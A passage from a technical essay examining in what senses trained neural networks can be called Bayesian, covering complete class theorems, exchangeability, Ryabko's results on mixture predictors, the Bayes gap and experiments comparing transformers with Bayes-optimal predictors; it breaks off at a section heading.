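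| Buy only the dry ticket | $0.60 | −$0.40 | 40% or less |
| Buy both | $0.20 | $0.20 | None |

Each purchase is E-admissible on its own, but together they guarantee a loss of 20 cents. Declining at least one of them must also have been admissible, because Schervish and colleagues prove that a combination of bets can't guarantee a loss if accepting is the only admissible choice for each one. To be sure of avoiding the loss, the buyer has to treat the two purchases as one plan, and any plan that isn't dominated is Bayes for some prior in the range. But when new tickets go on sale next week, the buyer may act on a different prior from the same range.

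### What this means for trained networks

The training loss is a single number for each network, so ranking networks by it gives a complete ordering. Thornley's objection therefore doesn't affect step 2 of the argument about AI, as long as "dominated" means dominated on the training loss.

A predictor trained on log loss also has to give a single forecast. A forecaster whose probabilities for heads range from 25% to 75% can state any number in that range, and each is best for some prior in the set. Stating 90% is worse than stating 75% under every prior in the set. Because losses add up over a sequence, a single prior has to fit all the forecasts in it, just as one had to fit both ticket purchases.

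The objection does matter for the goals a network acquires, because the training loss ranks policies, and the network's own ranking of outcomes can be different. Suppose developers penalize a network for choosing A-minus over A, and for departing from even odds when it chooses between B and either A or A-minus. A network that minimizes this loss is optimal under every prior over these choices, yet it behaves as if it had a preferential gap. Gaps could also arise by accident, because if training never requires a choice between the egg and the album, the loss doesn't depend on how the network would choose between them.

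Such gaps would cause problems at step 4, where we infer a prior and a loss from a network's past choices and use them to predict its behaviour in new situations. A network that chose A-minus over B yesterday might choose B over A today, and no complete ranking in which A is better than A-minus would have predicted both choices.

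## What it can mean to call a network Bayesian

The argument about AI starts with a "Bayes policy" and ends with a "Bayesian agent", and the meaning of "Bayesian" changes between the two. Calling a network that forecasts sequences "Bayesian" can mean at least five things, which the table lists roughly from the weakest claim to the strongest.

| Claim about the network | Test |
|---|---|
| Its forecasts form one joint distribution over sequences | Multiply the forecasts along each sequence and check that the results add up to 1 |
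| It is a Bayes policy for some prior over a stated set of states | Look for such a prior, or for a rival that beats the network by a fixed margin in every state |
| Its forecasts imply a prior over hidden parameters, such as a coin's rate of heads | Check the forecasts for a suitable symmetry, such as indifference to the order of the flips |
| It matches the posterior predictive for its task prior | Measure the *Bayes gap*, the network's extra expected loss over that posterior predictive |
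| It carries beliefs internally and updates them | Find the beliefs in the network's activations, alter them, and see whether the forecasts change to match |

The order is only rough because a network could carry and update beliefs that start from the wrong prior.

### A test that every predictor passes

Any next-token predictor passes the first test, even a network with random weights. Its probability for two heads and then a tail is its forecast of a head, times its forecast of a second head after the first, times its forecast of a tail after both. The forecasts at each point add up to 1, so the probabilities of all eight three-flip sequences do too. Ryabko (2020), in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors*, points out that predictors and sources of data are therefore the same kind of object, a probability distribution over infinite sequences. Only a network that can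 compute the same probability in more than one way can fail the test, such as one that fills in blanks in any order and gives the same pair of words different probabilities depending on which blank it fills first.

Being Bayes for some prior can be just as easy. Suppose a coin has landed heads k times in n flips. Laplace's rule gives the next flip a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of landing heads. A contrarian rule gives (n − k + 1)/(n + 2), which fits the reasoning of a gambler who thinks tails are due after a run of heads.

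| Sequence | Probability under Laplace's rule | Probability under the contrarian rule |
|---|---|---|
| HHH | 1/4 | 1/24 |
| HHT | 1/12 | 1/8 |
| HTH | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| THH | 1/12 | 1/6 |

The other four sequences have the same probabilities with heads and tails swapped.

If each of the eight sequences counts as a state, both rules are Bayes policies, and the table gives their priors. Updating then means crossing out the sequences that the flips have ruled out. After two heads, only HHH and HHT remain. The contrarian prior gives them probabilities of 1/24 and 1/8, so the forecast for a third head is 1/4, the same as the contrarian rule's. A prior can be constructed in this way for every predictor.

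No predictor dominates another in this set-up either. If one predictor has a lower log loss than another on some sequence, it gives that sequence a higher probability. Since the probabilities add up to 1, it must give some other sequence a lower probability, and so have a higher loss there. So every predictor, trained or not, is both non-dominated and Bayes.

If the states are coins with fixed rates of heads, no prior produces the contrarian rule. Any such coin gives HHT, HTH and THH the same probability, and so does any average of coins, but the contrarian rule gives HHT less than the other two. The rule is also dominated by a predictor that gives each of the three orders their average probability, 11/72, and averages the orders of two tails and a head in the same way. That predictor has a lower expected loss for every coin that can land both ways, and the same expected loss for a coin that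 always lands the same way.

### Any behaviour maximizes something

AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* recounts a similar objection by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, that any behaviour, even that of a creature that just twitches, maximizes expected utility for some utility function. The same is true of losses. If the loss is 0 whenever an agent does what its policy prescribes after that exact history, and 1 otherwise, the policy has zero loss and no alternative can do better. Even taking an umbrella only under clear skies is optimal under such a loss, though no prior made it optimal under the original losses. Shah concludes that coherence theorems alone cannot show that an intelligent system will pursue goals. The case for expecting goals has to rest on something else, such as what people train the system to do.

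Training removes much of this freedom, because developers choose the loss. For example, a system rewarded for reaching a destination gets no reward for twitching. If a predictor is trained on log loss, we cannot tailor the loss to its behaviour. But we can still choose what counts as a state. If we treat each sequence as its own state, we can find a prior that makes any set of sequential forecasts Bayesian, much as Shah's construction finds a utility function that makes any actions optimal.

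### From exchangeable forecasts to a hidden coin

A more informative test starts from the forecasts and asks whether they determine a prior. A sequence is *exchangeable* if its probability doesn't depend on the order of its items. Laplace's rule passes, because it gives every sequence with k heads in n flips the same probability:

k! (n − k)! / (n + 1)!

By *de Finetti's theorem*, an infinite sequence of flips is exchangeable if and only if its probabilities are those of drawing a coin from some prior and then flipping it independently. This prior is unique, and for Laplace's rule it is uniform, so all rates of heads from 0 to 1 are equally likely. If the rate is θ, a particular sequence of n flips with k heads has probability θ^k (1 − θ)^(n−k), and averaging this over all θ from 0 to 1 gives the formula above. Dividing the probability of the flips so far followed by another head by the probability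 of the flips so far gives (k + 1)/(n + 2). So anyone who follows Laplace's rule makes the same forecasts as a Bayesian with a uniform prior, even if they never explicitly use a prior.

The theorem requires an infinite sequence. Suppose an urn holds one red and one blue ball, and someone draws both without replacement. The two possible orders are equally likely, so the draws are exchangeable. But no prior over coins gives this distribution, because the two draws always differ in color, while every coin has some chance of landing the same way twice.

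*What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) describes a version of the theorem for sequences in which each item depends on the one before. In this version, a sequence's probability may depend only on its first item and on how often each possible step from one item to the next occurs. HHTH and HTHH, for example, must be equally likely, because both start with a head and contain one step from head to head, one from head to tail and one from tail to head. If every item also keeps recurring, the forecasts imply a prior over tables of transition probabilities.

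An exchangeable predictor of coin flips also has the *martingale property*, which means that its expected next forecast equals its present one. In any joint distribution, the present forecast for the flip after next is the average of the forecasts the predictor might make after seeing the next flip, weighted by their probabilities. Under exchangeability, the next flip and the one after it have the same probability of heads, so this average must equal the present forecast for the next flip.

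After two heads in two flips, Laplace's rule forecasts a head with probability 3/4. If a head comes, the forecast rises to 4/5, and if a tail comes, it falls to 3/5. The expected next forecast is 3/4 × 4/5 + 1/4 × 3/5 = 3/4, the same as the current forecast. The contrarian rule fails this test, because after one head its forecast is 1/3 but its expected next forecast is 5/12. Since the test doesn't require knowing the prior, researchers have also tried it on language models.

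A predictor can pass the martingale test without being exchangeable. One that starts at 1/2 and moves halfway towards each outcome (1 for heads, 0 for tails) has the martingale property, but gives HHT a probability of 3/64 and THH 5/64. A Bayesian predictor can also fail the test. Someone certain that heads and tails alternate will swing between forecasts of 0 and 1, as they should if the states are alternating sequences.

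### Reading the prior from a network

Aswadi and colleagues use these theorems to extract a prior from a trained transformer. They let the network generate a long sequence by sampling from its own forecasts, and they record the share of 1s. Each run gives one approximate draw from the network's implied prior over the rate of 1s. If every run continues the same initial sequence, the draws come from the network's implied posterior instead.

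They tried this on a transformer trained on coin sequences, with each sequence's rate of 1s drawn uniformly. The transformer's implied prior was close to uniform. After it saw five 1s and 27 0s, its implied posterior closely matched the correct one, whose mean is 18%.

Comparing forecasts isn't enough to distinguish beliefs, because Aswadi and colleagues show that different beliefs can lead to the same forecasts. Suppose an outcome is the sum of two inputs, each multiplied by an unknown coefficient, plus some noise. When both inputs are 1, the outcome is 1. Under one prior, both coefficients are then probably about one half. Under another, one is probably near 1 and the other near 0, but it's unclear which is which. Both priors give the same average forecast when the inputs are 1 and −1, but the outcome is likely to be near that average under the first prior and well above or below it under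 the second.

The same problem arises with coin flips over short horizons. One prior puts equal probability on a coin that lands heads 21.1% of the time and a coin that lands heads 78.9% of the time (more exactly, 1/2 ± 1/√12). This prior gives every sequence of up to three flips the same probability as the uniform prior does. Their forecasts first differ on the fourth flip. After three heads, the uniform prior gives an 80% chance of another head, and the two-coin prior gives 77.8%. With longer runs of heads, the uniform prior's forecast approaches 100%, but the two-coin prior's never exceeds 78.9%. A test on short sequences could therefore miss a difference that matters a great deal on long ones.

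The sampling method requires the sequences the network generates to be at least approximately exchangeable in the long run, which is hard to verify. Aswadi and colleagues trained a transformer on only eight regression tasks. Its implied prior matched those eight tasks, and so did its implied posterior on data from one of them. On data from a new task, its implied posterior matched neither the correct posterior for the eight tasks nor the one for the broader distribution they were drawn from. Aswadi and colleagues don't know whether the network departs from both posteriors or the method fails in that case.

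### The task prior and internal beliefs

The claim that a network matches the posterior predictive for the task prior is stronger, because the researcher's choice of training data fixes that prior in advance. Training on log loss favors this match. The expected loss is the sum of an unavoidable part, from the randomness of the data, and the Bayes gap, which is zero only if the network's forecasts match the posterior predictive on every sequence that can occur. Aswadi and colleagues note that a network reaches a zero gap only in an idealized limit, with unlimited data, enough capacity and perfect optimization.

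A predictor can have a clear implied prior that differs from the task prior. Suppose the training data come from the two coins described earlier (fair and 90% heads, at even odds). Laplace's rule is exactly Bayesian for the uniform prior, but not for this one. It gives a 50% chance of heads on the first flip, where the posterior predictive gives 70%, and its extra expected loss on that flip is 0.08. After three heads, it gives 80%, where the posterior predictive gives 84%.

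These tests of forecasts cannot show that a network contains beliefs. Researchers have decoded posteriors from the activations of small transformers, but decoding alone leaves some doubt about whether the network uses a posterior. Laplace's rule needs only the number of heads, k, and the number of flips, n. These counts determine the whole posterior over the coin's rate, so anyone who finds them in a network can compute a posterior, even if the network uses them only to calculate a fraction. A better test is to change the stored count of heads and check whether every later forecast changes as it would after an extra head. The evidence would be stronger still if the same stored count also guided a different task, such as choosing between bets on the coin.

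### Bayesian inference over weights

"Bayesian" can also describe the training process. Here the unknown is which function the network should compute, the prior is the distribution of functions that random weights produce, and the evidence is the training data. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost*, Chris Mingard and colleagues (2021) found a strong correlation between how often stochastic gradient descent arrived at a function and that function's posterior probability.

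Whether training resembles Bayesian inference is independent of whether the finished network updates on its input. Training could produce each possible image classifier with exactly its Bayesian posterior probability, yet the resulting classifier might treat each image separately and learn nothing from a sequence of them. A network that updates perfectly in context could also come from a training process that does not resemble Bayesian inference at all.

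Drawing one function from a posterior also differs from averaging over all of them. After three heads from one of the two coins, a Bayesian who averages gives another head a probability of 84%, but one who draws one coin from the posterior gives it either 90% or 50%.

### When the true source is among the states

The remaining question is how much a predictor loses by being Bayesian over a given set of states. Under log loss, a Bayes policy's joint distribution is a mixture of the states' distributions, weighted by the prior. Ryabko's book proves one theorem in favour of mixtures and another against them.

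In the favourable theorem, the data come from one of the sources in a set. For any predictor, Bayesian or not, there is a mixture of sources from the set whose expected loss on the first n items exceeds the predictor's by at most 8 log n plus smaller terms, whichever source is the true one. For 1,000 items, the main term is about 55, or 0.055 per item. For a million items, it is about 0.00011 per item. Unlike Wald's theorem, this one requires no compactness or continuity and holds for any set of sources over a finite alphabet.

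The proof that the penalty is so small uses a group of sources that each give certain sequences about R times the probability that the rival predictor gives them. It picks sources from the group one at a time, always choosing the one whose sequences cover the most of the rival's remaining probability. After about R × n picks, any source in the group gives almost no probability to those of its sequences that are still uncovered. The mixture can therefore give each chosen source a prior weight of roughly 1/(R × n). With that weight, a source contributes about 1/n of the rival's probability on sequences where its own probability is R times the rival's. R cancels, leaving only powers of n, whose logarithm is a multiple of log n.

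The penalty cannot always stay below a constant. Suppose each source is a fixed sequence of 0s and 1s that ends in endless 0s, and the rival forecasts 50% every time. There are only countably many such sequences, so a mixture has to put nearly all its weight on those whose endless 0s begin early. That leaves too little weight for the 2^n possible beginnings of length n, so on some of them the mixture does worse than the rival by an amount that grows with n. Even so, a mixture that includes every source predicts much better in the long run, because its total loss on any one source stays finite while the rival's keeps growing by 0.69 per item.

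Ryabko also derives a complete class theorem for the long-run average loss per item, measured relative to a forecaster who knows the source. For every predictor, some mixture of countably many sources does at least as well on every source in the set. But there may be no non-dominated predictors. If no predictor can bring this loss to zero on every source, any given predictor has a positive loss on at least one of them. Averaging its joint distribution equally with that source's brings the loss there to zero. It also adds at most ln 2 to the total loss on any other source, which doesn't change the long-run average. The new predictor therefore dominates the old one, and can itself be dominated in the same way. In such problems, training cannot produce a policy that is non-dominated in this long-run sense.

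### When the true source is missing

Ryabko (2016), in *Things Bayes can't do*, drops the assumption that the data come from the set. He treats the members of the set as experts and defines a predictor's *regret* as its extra loss over the best expert for the data. A mixture always does well against finitely many experts. With equal prior weights on 1,000 experts, for example, its total regret never exceeds ln 1,000 (about 6.9), whatever the data. But Ryabko constructs an uncountable set of experts for which every mixture's regret grows in proportion to the length of the data, although another predictor's average regret goes to zero.

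Each item in the data is 0, 1 or 2. Each expert has its own infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, in which the long-run fraction of 1s is 1/3. As long as the data match this sequence, the expert forecasts a 1 with probability 1/3 and a 0 with probability 2/3. After the first mismatch, it forecasts a 2 with certainty for every later item.

Suppose the data are exactly one of these sequences. The expert with the same sequence has an average loss of 0.64 per item, as does a coin predictor that always gives probability 1/3 to a 1 and 2/3 to a 0. A mixture of the experts does much worse because, after each item, every expert whose sequence had a different item there gives probability 1 to a 2 coming next, but the data contain no 2s.

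In a finite example with 30 items, ten of them 1s, there are about 30 million possible orders, so we need one expert for each. By the end, all the experts except the right one have given the data zero probability. The mixture's probability for the data is therefore the right expert's probability divided by 30 million, which adds 17.2 to the loss.

| Predictor | Total log loss on the 30 items |
|---|---|
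| The expert with the right sequence | 19.1 |
| The coin predictor | 19.1 |
| Equal probabilities for 0, 1 and 2 | 33.0 |
| The mixture with equal weights | 36.3 |

Changing the weights doesn't help, because raising one expert's weight leaves less for the others. In the infinite version, every mixture has an average loss of at least 1.27 per item on typical sequences. That is twice the coin predictor's loss and worse than the 1.10 from treating 0, 1 and 2 as equally likely. The predictor with vanishing average regret combines the coin predictor with two others for different kinds of data, such as sequences that are all 2s from some point on.

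### Why the choice of states matters

The two theorems are consistent because they concern different data. Ryabko's experts do badly on data that none of them would generate. If one of them generated the data, the data would soon depart from that expert's own sequence and then consist entirely of 2s, which a mixture can easily learn to predict.

The coin predictor that beats every mixture of experts is also Bayesian, but its prior is over different states. If the states are the fixed sequences, and the prior is the distribution produced by flipping a coin with a 1/3 chance of a 1, the mixture is exactly the coin predictor. Ryabko therefore says that the result isn't about Bayesian versus non-Bayesian inference, and argues that other standard ways of combining the experts would fail too. The book's advice is to choose a set of sources large enough to include the true one, even if no predictor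 can then bring the average loss to zero.

Mixtures work for some large sets of experts. Ryabko's book shows that some mixture has vanishing average regret, whatever the data, when the experts are all sources with a finite memory, in which each item depends only on some fixed number of earlier ones. No predictor of any kind achieves this when the experts are all stationary sources, whose statistics don't change over time. In an intermediate case, a predictor has to do well only on data that at least one expert predicts with vanishing average loss. If any predictor can do this, some mixture of the experts can too.

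Even with a fixed set of states, whether a Bayesian predictor learns anything can depend on the prior. In an example from Ryabko's book, state k produces k 0s and then only 1s, and the actual data are all 0s. If the prior weight of state k is 1/2^k, the predicted probability of another 0 stays at 50%, even after a million 0s. If the weight is proportional to 1/k², that probability reaches 99% after 100 0s. Both predictors are Bayesian, and both priors give every state positive weight.

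Someone who calls a language model Bayesian needs to name the states. If each possible text is a state, calling the model Bayesian means only that it forecasts text. If the states are 1,000 authors with known styles, the order in which the model reads two independent passages by the same unknown author shouldn't affect its forecasts for a third. Once the model is nearly certain who the author is, its forecasts should also be close to that author's style.

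## Whether training produces non-dominated policies

Step 1 of the argument about AI assumes that strong training yields a non-dominated policy. But gradient descent lowers the average loss on data from one distribution, rather than comparing policies state by state. Suppose a small change to a network's weights would raise its loss on a fair coin by 0.01 and lower its loss on a coin that lands heads 90% of the time by 0.02. Neither version dominates the other. If the two coins are equally common in the training data, the change lowers the average loss by 0.005, so training tends to make it. If nine sequences in ten come from the fair coin, the change raises the average loss by 0.007, so training tends not to make it.

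For predictors, minimizing this average leads to a stronger conclusion than steps 1 and 2 together. The predictor with the lowest expected log loss is Bayesian for one particular prior, the task prior, and the proof doesn't need a complete class theorem.

### Why the best predictor is Bayesian

Let P(θ) be the task prior's weight on source θ, P(x | θ) the probability that this source produces the sequence x, and Q(x) the probability that the predictor gives to x, which is the product of its forecasts along the sequence. The expected log loss is

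sum over θ of P(θ) × sum over x of P(x | θ) × (−log Q(x))

The predictor never sees θ, so Q(x) is the same for every source, and we can add up the sources first. The sum of P(θ) × P(x | θ) over all sources is P(x), the overall probability of x in the training data. Adding and subtracting log P(x) then splits the loss in two:

expected loss = −sum of P(x) log P(x) + sum of P(x) log (P(x) / Q(x))

The first term is the *entropy* of the data, which no predictor can change. The second is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* of Q from P. For every positive y, ln y is at most y − 1, with equality only at y = 1. Setting y = Q(x)/P(x) and averaging over x shows that the divergence is never negative and is zero only if Q equals P. The best predictor therefore gives every sequence its probability under the mixture of sources, so its forecasts are the posterior predictive for the task prior.

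The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the second term, called the Bayes gap, is also a sum over tokens. Each token contributes the average divergence between the posterior predictive and the network's forecast. For example, suppose the two coins are equally common, each sequence has two flips, and a predictor always forecasts heads with probability 70%.

| Flips so far | Probability | Posterior predictive for heads | Divergence of the 70% forecast |
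|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 70% | 0 |
| One head | 0.7 | 75.7% | 0.008 |
| One tail | 0.3 | 56.7% | 0.040 |

Weighting the divergences by their probabilities gives a Bayes gap of 0.018. The entropy is 1.204, and the predictor's total expected loss is 1.222.

Feder and Urbanke (2026) point out in *Learning Source Structure* that the gap has to be non-negative only if the test sequences come from the task prior. On the fair coin alone, a network that always forecasts 50% does better than the posterior predictive, which starts at 70%.

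Training can produce the posterior predictive without anyone calculating a posterior. Suppose there are 10,000 training sequences, half from each coin. About 625 of the fair coin's sequences and 3,645 of the biased coin's begin with three heads. The next flip is heads in about 312 and 3,281 of these, respectively. Together, that is 84% of the sequences that begin with three heads, which matches the Bayesian forecast. To make the same forecast, a network only has to learn how often heads comes next after three heads. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, describe such data as already filtered by Bayes' rule, so training turns an inference problem into a regression problem.

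### The task prior as the network's prior

Changing the training data changes the ideal predictor's prior. If a researcher switches from equal numbers of fair and biased coins to nine fair coins for every biased one, the best first forecast falls from 70% to 54%.

Ortega and colleagues assume that the true source is among those in the training mixture. If it is, a source's rarity adds little to the ideal predictor's loss. On a source with prior weight w, the predictor's total loss exceeds that of a forecaster who knows the source by at most log(1/w). For a source that produces one training sequence in a million, the bound is about 20 bits (a *bit* is 0.69 in natural-log units), however long the sequence is.

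*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) applied this picture to language models. In their account, each training document has a hidden concept, such as "biography", which controls a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits words. To predict the next word, a model has to infer the concept. A prompt that lists several people and their nationalities can make the model infer "biography" and supply the next nationality.

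However, the joins between examples make such prompts unlike ordinary text. A biography might move from a name to a nationality to an occupation, but it rarely jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues prove that the most likely answer is still correct in the limit of many examples if each example provides more evidence for the right concept than an unnatural join can provide against it. Suppose each example favours the right concept by 3 bits and each join favours a wrong one by at most 1 bit. Ten examples then shift the odds towards the right concept by at least 20 bits, a factor of about a million.

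This proof assumes that the model fits the training distribution exactly, without showing that gradient descent achieves this. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, showed that Bayes-optimal agents are fixed points of this kind of training, so training that reaches one stays there, but that alone doesn't show that training will reach one.

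### Several objectives

The complete class theorem is still useful when developers don't specify how to average losses. Suppose a team tests several finished models on coding and translation, and discards any model that another beats on one test and at least matches on the other. If the team also compares the models against lotteries between them, every survivor minimizes some weighted sum of the two losses, although nobody chose the weights. These weights describe how much each test matters, so they aren't beliefs about the world. If the team does choose weights, as developers may when they combine objectives to post-train a language model, the training loss is again a single average and the theorem isn't needed.

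### Training for the worst case

Developers can also train for the worst case instead of the average. A *minimax* policy has the lowest possible maximum risk. If there are finitely many states and the risk set is convex, a minimax policy is Bayes for some prior.

The proof uses the same kind of separating surface as before. Let v be the minimax policy's highest risk. No policy has a risk below v in every state, so a surface separates the risk set from the points whose coordinates are all below v. The surface's tilt gives a prior under which every policy has an average risk of at least v. The minimax policy's risk is at most v in every state, so its average risk under this prior is v, the lowest possible. Statisticians call this prior *least favourable*, because under any other prior the best average risk is v or less.

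For example, if we forecast the first flip of one of the two coins and want to minimize the higher of the two expected log losses, the best forecast is 50%. The least favourable prior puts all its weight on the fair coin, because that coin is harder to predict. Training to minimize the worst raw loss can therefore put all the weight on the noisiest source.

*Regret* avoids this by subtracting the lowest loss achievable on each coin, which shifts the risk set without changing its shape. The forecast with the lowest maximum regret is 71.5%, with a regret of 0.10 on either coin. It is the Bayes forecast for a prior of 54% on the biased coin, and it stays the same whatever the mix of coins in the training data. Ordinary training would favour a forecast of 50.4% if 99% of training sequences came from the fair coin.

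The result depends on which policies count as achievable. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines a version of regret for agents that see only part of their environment by comparing a policy with the best one in a restricted class. Even then, every policy may have some regret in at least one environment, just as no single forecast is best for both coins. If the restricted class isn't convex, its minimax policy may not be Bayes within the class for any prior. A minimax policy can also be dominated, because it may have needlessly high regret in one environment without raising its maximum regret.

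### What a small Bayes gap guarantees

Real networks don't reach a Bayes gap of exactly zero, so the argument depends on what a small gap implies. Feder and Urbanke report gaps below 0.01 bits per token for their largest models. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality converts this into a bound on *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two forecasts give to any event:

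total variation distance ≤ √(KL divergence / 2), with the divergence in natural-log units

A gap of 0.01 bits is 0.0069 nats, so the average distance is at most about 0.06. For example, forecasting 56% when the posterior predictive is 50% gives a gap of about 0.01 bits.

Small differences like this can change an action, but they usually increase the expected loss only slightly. In the umbrella problem, taking the umbrella is worthwhile if the probability of rain is above 20%. Someone who believes the probability is 19% when the correct figure is 21% leaves the umbrella at home, and their expected loss is 2.1 instead of 2.

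A gap of 0.01 bits per token adds up to 10 bits over a 1,000-token text. On a typical text, the mixture's probability could then be around 1,000 times the network's, and Pinsker's inequality no longer gives a useful bound for the text as a whole.

Rare prompts are a bigger problem. An average gap of 0.01 bits is compatible with a divergence of 10,000 bits on one prompt in a million. If the network gives every token a probability of at least one in a million, the divergence on a single token is at most 20 bits. But with the same average gap, the network could still diverge by about 20 bits on one prompt in 2,000 and match the posterior predictive everywhere else.

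The same arithmetic limits how much a policy can be dominated. Suppose a policy's average risk is within ε of the minimum, and another policy has no higher risk in any state. In a state with prior weight w, the second policy's risk can be lower by at most ε/w, because a larger difference would put its average risk below the minimum. If ε is 0.01 bits per token, the limit is 0.1 bits per token on a source that supplies 10% of the training data, and again 10,000 bits per token on a source that supplies one sequence in a million.

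Suppose a network gives the correct forecasts for the two coins, except that after 20 tails in a row it forecasts heads with probability 10%, perhaps because it has learned that long runs tend to continue. Both coins land heads at least half the time, so the same network with a 50% forecast there would have a lower expected loss with either coin, and the original network is dominated. But 20 tails in a row occur in only about one sequence in two million, so the mistake raises the average loss by less than a millionth of a bit, and a training run of a million sequences would probably contain no such case. The mistake would still matter a great deal to anyone who later used the network on a coin that had just landed tails 20 times.

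The case for applying Xie and colleagues' theorem to real models is weaker because the prompts it covers are improbable under the training distribution. The problem appears in their own experiments on an artificial dataset, where larger models were more accurate on in-context tasks than smaller models with the same training loss.

### Splitting in-context error in two

Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, study how fast the Bayes gap shrinks with more training. They use squared error instead of log loss, so the best prediction is the posterior mean. For each new input, the task prior and the examples so far give a distribution of possible correct values, and a network's expected squared error splits into

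(prediction − posterior mean)² + posterior variance

If the correct value is equally likely to be 0 or 10, a prediction of 6 has an expected squared error of (36 + 16)/2 = 26. Of this, 1 comes from missing the mean of 5, and the other 25 remains whatever the prediction is. The first part, averaged over prompts, is the Bayes gap for squared error, and more training can reduce it. The second part falls only when the network sees more examples in its input.

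In their set-up, each training prompt comes from a randomly chosen family of tasks, such as linear regression. The prompt contains p examples of one function from that family, with noise, and there are N prompts. Ignoring logarithmic factors and constants, their upper bound on the expected Bayes gap is

m^(−2α/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N

Here m is the number of features the network computes for each example, d is the number of input variables plus one, and α, which is at most 1, measures how smoothly the posterior mean varies with the examples. More features let the network approximate the posterior mean better but need more data to fit. With the best choice of m, the first two terms shrink together like (pN)^(−2α/(d + 2α)). With five input variables and α = 1, the exponent is −1/4, so halving this part of the bound takes 16 times as much data.

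The bound applies to a simplified transformer that gives every example equal attention. This suits the problem because the order of the examples doesn't affect the posterior mean, but attention in real transformers depends on the content. The bound also assumes that training finds the weights with the lowest training loss, so it doesn't show whether gradient descent finds them.

Wakayama and Suzuki also show that, after k examples, the average posterior variance is at most the minimax risk for the true family plus a term for uncertainty about which family is the true one. That term shrinks exponentially with k if each example provides some evidence against the wrong families.

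A third result covers new prompts whose inputs have a different distribution from those in training. The Bayes gap can change by at most a constant times the distance between the two prompt distributions, where the constant depends on how sharply the network and the posterior mean respond to their inputs. A small gap in training therefore guarantees less as the input distribution moves further from the training distribution.

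To test the theory, Wakayama and Suzuki trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style transformer with ordinary attention on a mix of linear and nonlinear regression tasks. The Bayes gap generally fell as either N or p increased. A curve based on the theory, using both N and p, explained 91% of the variation in the gap, compared with 3% for a curve using N alone and 2% for one using p alone. They treat this as support for the general trend but don't conclude that the exponents in the bound are exact.

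After training on 12.8 million prompts, the network had a Bayes gap below 0.01. Once it had seen about three or four examples, it predicted almost as well as a Bayesian who knew the family from the start. A harder test used three families, and the table gives mean squared errors at the lowest noise level.

| Examples seen | Network | Bayesian who must infer the family | Bayesian who knows the family |
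|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.15 | 18.03 | 4.06 |
| 3 | 1.81 | 1.74 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 0.156 | 0.109 | 0.013 |

The network's error stays close to the first Bayesian's in absolute terms. But after five examples it is 43% higher, because the unavoidable error has become so small that even a small gap is large in relative terms. This gap would barely affect an average over all prompt lengths.

### From good performance to a world model

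Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, use an agent's performance to infer what it must have learned, without assuming that it is rational or minimizes an average loss. The agent receives a goal, which may be a sequence of subgoals or a choice between such sequences. Its *failure rate* is δ if its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest possible for every goal up to a certain length. They prove that the agent's choices then determine the approximate probability of each outcome of each action.

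Suppose a robot pushes a stiff door that opens 30% of the time. The robot achieves its goal if it presses a left button and the door then opens at most k times in 100 pushes, or if it presses a right button and the door then opens more than k times. An optimal robot presses the right button for every k up to 29 and the left button from 30 onwards. An observer can vary k, record which button the robot presses, and estimate that the door opens about 30% of the time, even if the robot never states a probability.

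If the true probability is P and the agent can handle goals with up to n subgoals, the error of the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For the door, with n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.02. The guarantee again doesn't cover rare events. If the door opened once in 1,000 pushes, the error could be 0.0015, so the robot could act as if the door never opened.

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, and that the agent observes them fully and can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the probabilities don't change over time, that the agent never randomizes, and that the goals take more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can reach one-step goals optimally without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities.

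An experiment with 20 states and five actions relaxed the requirement that agents do well on every goal. The agents failed completely at some goals, but the average error of the recovered model still shrank roughly like 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

This conclusion differs from that of a complete class theorem. The decision theorist Leonard Savage showed how to fit beliefs and utilities to choices that satisfy certain axioms, but one can also fit a model to an agent that acts at random and has learned nothing. Richens and colleagues recover the environment's actual behaviour from the agent's policy. The agent may not use this information to plan, however, and their theorem doesn't show that it holds a prior over several possible environments or updates it on evidence.

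*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that randomize, provided that their failure rate δ is below 1/2. An agent with a higher failure rate could choose its button by tossing a coin every time, and its choices would reveal nothing.

Cifuentes also covers agents that can't fully observe the state, but the goals must refer to the hidden states themselves, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. In the proof, the best strategy after the first move is to act at random, which works because taking a long time isn't penalized. The result fails if the goals refer only to what the agent observes. For example, when every state looks the same, an agent can be optimal without knowing how one state leads to another.

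The bets in Nayebi's theorem, described earlier, may not reveal an agent's probabilities even if it always chooses correctly, because an agent betting for or against an event makes the same choice whether it thinks the event is 60% or 90% likely. Having the agent choose between betting on the event and entering lotteries with known chances of winning reveals more about its probabilities. With ten lotteries, at 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, an agent that always makes the better choice reveals each probability to within about 5 percentage points. With an average shortfall of 1%, the bound on the typical error (the root mean square) rises to 15 points. This bound is an average over the histories and events in the test, so the error can be much larger for those that the test rarely includes.

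## Experiments where trained networks match the Bayes-optimal policy

Training on log loss pushes a network towards the posterior predictive for its task prior, but only experiments can show how close it gets. In most of these experiments, researchers choose a prior over tasks, draw a fresh task from it for each training sequence, and train a network on the sequences. They then calculate the exact Bayesian forecasts for the same prior and compare them with the network's forecasts on new sequences. The tasks have to be simple enough to calculate the Bayesian forecasts exactly, such as predicting coin flips or fitting a line. This design doesn't work for ordinary text, because nobody can write down the prior that text comes from.

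### Bandits and function families

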